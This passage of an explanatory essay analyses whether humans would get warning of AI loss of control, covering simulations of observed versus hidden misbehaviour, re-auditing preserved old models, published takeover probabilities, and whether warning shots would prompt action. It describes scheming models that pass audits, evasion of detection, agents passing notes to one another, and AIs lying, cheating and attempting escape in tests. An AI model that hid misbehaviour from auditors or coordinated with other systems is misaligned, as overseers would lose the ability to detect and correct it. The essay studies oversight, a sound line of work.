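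Observed misbehaviour would give some warning. At its central estimate of growth, EleutherAI expects that in about a year AI will contribute as much to AI development as people do. If observed misbehaviour is no higher at that point than it is today, the chance of ending below 10% rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. By the time AI labour is five times human labour, the chance is 79% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today and 22% if it is higher.

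These figures imply that only about a fifth of the simulated worlds would get the reassuring result when AI and human labour are equal, and four in ten of those would still end badly. For every good path in the simulation, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. People could therefore never become confident that things were going well, though they could become confident that things were going badly.

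A sudden change for the worse should be easier to see. Suppose auditors catch only a tenth of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 5% to 50%. The observed rate would rise from 0.5% to 5%, a tenfold increase that auditors could hardly miss. In the story of *AI 2027*, a new model is suddenly much less cooperative than the one before. EleutherAI expects that this would cause a temporary rise in observed misbehaviour, because the new model would need time to develop better ways to hide.

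That is reasonable if AI systems learn to hide through practice after deployment, but a model could also learn to hide during training. Greenblatt is concerned about such models, which he describes as schemers that can reliably hide. If a treacherous model could pass every audit on its first day, observed misbehaviour would not rise, even if the model replaced every other AI in use.

### Testing old models with new tools

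EleutherAI's main proposal is to keep old models and test them again as auditing improves. An old model can't develop new ways to evade detection, so better audits should find a growing share of what it did wrong. If auditors apply the methods of year t′ to a model from year t, the share they can observe is

o(t, t′) = m(t′) / (m(t′) + e(t)),

where m now stands for the total stock of detection methods and e is the evasion that the old model benefits from.

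Suppose a 2026 model misbehaves on 8% of its tasks and e is 1. If m is 1 in 2026 and grows to 3, 7 and 15 over the next three years, audits of that model would find misbehaviour on 4%, 6%, 7% and 7.5% of tasks. Auditors could see the results levelling off near 8% and conclude that they had originally missed about half of the misbehaviour. They could then use that figure to interpret audits of newer models.

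Some evidence supports the rising part of this pattern. Anthropic publishes scores for misaligned behaviour when it releases a model, and the same older models have tended to score worse on later versions of its tests. But the AI models that judge the results have changed too, so the later tests may have been stricter. The scores also haven't levelled off yet, so nobody can use them to estimate how much misbehaviour remains hidden.

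Results could level off before auditors had found nearly everything. Auditors might run out of ideas, and a treacherous model might behave well in every situation they thought to recreate. The method works better against patient systems that commit rare acts of sabotage, since each act leaves something for later auditors to find. If such systems became more common, results for successive models would probably take longer to level off, which would be a warning sign.

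For any of this to work, companies have to keep more than the models. EleutherAI recommends also preserving the auditing tools and a representative sample of the tasks the models performed, including the software around them. Tasks are difficult to preserve when the agent searched the web, because the pages may have changed. EleutherAI also suggests using older, better-understood AI systems to develop new ones, which would give auditors more time to find problems before they spread.

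Another of its predictions can be tested without old models. If policy stays the same, the trend in observed misbehaviour should bend upwards as AI takes over more of the work, and researchers should find more cases of misbehaviour passing from one system to another. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May 2026 may be an early example, although passing on a habit within a training run is very different from shaping a successor.

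The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed monitoring for loss of control with a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning. Analysts using this method typically decide in advance which events would suggest that a threat is developing, then watch for them. Deciding in advance makes it harder to explain away each event as it happens.

### Published probabilities

People have published many probabilities for AI disasters, but often for different events. The most detailed come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with strong records of general prediction. The two groups spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed.

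| Source | Date | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | January 2025 | 25% | The first AIs able to replace top human experts are scheming |
| Alexander | March 2023 | About 33% | AI causes human extinction |
| Barnett | About 2023 | About 10% | A catastrophic AI takeover within about 50 years |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: concerned group | Spring 2023 | 20% (median) | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 |
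| Rosenberg and colleagues: sceptics | Spring 2023 | 0.12% (median) | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 |
| EleutherAI | 2026 | 65% of simulated worlds | The uncooperative share of AI labour ends above 10% |

Greenblatt's estimate is about what AIs want and whether they hide it. A scheming AI might never find an opportunity to act, or people might catch it. Alexander's estimate is about an outcome, which could result from a gradual loss of control without any takeover attempt. Barnett's estimate covers takeovers whether or not they lead to extinction. One reader asked Barnett whether he meant 50 calendar years or 50 years as fast-thinking AIs would experience them, which could make a large difference. Barnett thought a takeover might be significantly more likely in the very long run.

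Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Many successful takeovers wouldn't meet this definition. For example, the forecasters couldn't have counted a takeover that left most people alive and fairly prosperous.

*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* lists other people's estimates, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky. The list puts Christiano at 10% to 20% and the average person working on AI alignment at about 30%. Karnofsky gave 50%, but he was answering a somewhat different question. Alexander says he changes his own estimate more often than he can really justify.

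None of these numbers is a probability that misaligned AI systems would share a goal, and nobody seems to have published one. Without it, the risk of a united takeover is hard to estimate from the existing numbers. Suppose Greenblatt's 25% is right. The probability of schemers with a shared goal would then be 2.5% if schemers have a 10% chance of sharing a goal, and 22.5% if they have a 90% chance. The schemers would also have to attempt a takeover and succeed.

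Greenblatt's figure also shouldn't be multiplied by Alexander's or Barnett's, because those already make some allowance for how likely AIs are to be misaligned and to cooperate. All the estimates in the table except EleutherAI's predate the 2026 incidents, so the people who made them may have changed their minds.

The forecasters in Rosenberg's study changed their minds very little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. The two groups agreed more about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while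 the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg later published the research in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### Whether clear warnings are likely

A visible incident helps only if people draw the right lesson from it. Alexander imagines that people catch one cake-making robot with a hidden goal. They might suspect every similar robot, or they might decide that this one had gone wrong in a strange situation and that the others were fine. He compares the second reaction to a car company refusing to recall a faulty model, except that the robots would also be hiding the fault. He is not too optimistic about how people would respond, but he became slightly more so after seeing how strongly they reacted to fairly mild misbehaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He also thinks the pandemic showed that people can switch very quickly from underreacting to overreacting.

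*Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It points out that AI systems had already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, and that most people weren't very concerned. Each case was easy to dismiss because the behavior was rare, the setting was artificial, or the AI might have been playing a role. It argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the danger may never become obvious while the AI is still weak enough to stop.

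A clear disaster would probably involve a less capable AI, and people might blame the wrong thing. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could blame the terrorist and say that society needed better AI to defend itself. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that a smarter AI would have noticed.

If Anyone Builds It also doubts that AI companies could learn enough from a near-disaster. After a fire killed Apollo 1's three crew members in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. When an AI misbehaves, its developer can usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, but can't say exactly what went wrong inside it.

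This argument is strongest for accidents and misuse. It is weaker when people catch an AI deliberately deceiving them, because a smarter AI is then an obviously worse remedy. The attack on Hugging Face also makes it harder to dismiss misbehaviour as something that happens only in artificial settings. But investigating such incidents is much easier than deciding to stop building more capable AI.

### Whether people would respond

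Researchers who want to halt the development of more advanced AI have listed the conditions for a warning shot to work. It would have to happen early enough for people to act, and be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People would have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development in response, and someone would need to have a suitable policy ready.

If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of these eight conditions, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. The conditions aren't independent, since a horrifying event is also more likely to turn people against AI. There could also be many events, and people might respond to a series of smaller ones. Still, a terrible event might not be enough, because it could fail to meet one of the conditions.

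People would certainly react viscerally to a pandemic that someone created with AI, but they might never learn that AI was involved. They still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Even if they knew, they might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. Cyberattacks have also drawn varying amounts of attention. In 2021, criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, which led to petrol shortages and got the attention of the White House. But few people outside the security community remember a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours.

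The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. Most of the cases they examine involve people misusing AI or armies using it as intended. They leave AI systems that escape human control for future work, although those cases matter most to the dispute about takeover. An incident caused by an escaped AI would probably be easier to trace to its source than a pandemic, and it would be harder to present as a reason to build more AI.

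One of the main reasons for pessimism is that research that makes viruses more dangerous continued even after COVID-19, as *If Anyone Builds It* and one of Barnett's critics both point out. As a counterexample, the site notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an opportunity. A small AI disaster could likewise lead to strict limits on AI if people in government had already prepared them.

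### How much sceptics would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would change the forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI by 2100. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but expected real demonstrations to change their views. For both groups, one of the most informative events would be a finding by an evaluator such as METR that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to a later summary of the results, this would raise the sceptics' estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

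A disaster would apparently change the sceptics' minds less than the METR finding would. According to the same summary, they would raise their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of AI-caused incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. This means they thought such incidents were about 2.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. For the METR finding, the ratio is about 10. To go from 0.1% to 10%, they would need evidence with a ratio of about 111.

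This need not mean the sceptics were indifferent. A cyberattack could cost $10 billion without killing anyone, so some events that met the definition would be far less shocking than 100,000 deaths. The sceptics may also have kept their estimate low because they expected governments to react strongly to the warning, making a later catastrophe less likely. The researcher who wrote the summary doubted this second explanation, and asked what would happen when even a ten-year pause ended.

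People also don't have to think a catastrophe is likely before they act. Several of the sceptics considered even a 1% risk very serious, and one thought that policy should be the same whether the risk of a disaster killing most of humanity was 1% or 25%. The forecasters also expected to be influenced by whether their peers changed their minds, so a warning that convinced a few respected people could indirectly persuade others.

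Another proposal is to agree on a response before anything happens. Researchers could describe a demonstration to politicians or military leaders and ask them to accept that they would need to act if it succeeded. This would work best for events that are easy to recognise, such as an AI copying itself out of a company's computers. It would help less with a slow rise in misbehaviour, which has no obvious point at which to act.

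A warning helps only if the people who receive it are willing to listen. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI companies to OceanGate, which built a submersible and planned to monitor its hull for signs of failure. In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations warned that monitoring wasn't enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds, and the company fired him. The submersible imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board.

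EleutherAI's simulations suggest that people would usually have longer than that. In half of the simulated worlds where the uncooperative share eventually passed 20%, it did so more than about 1.4 years after AI labour caught up with human labour. But in a quarter of them it took five months or less, so a government that needed a year to pass a law would be too late in those worlds, even if it recognised the warning immediately.
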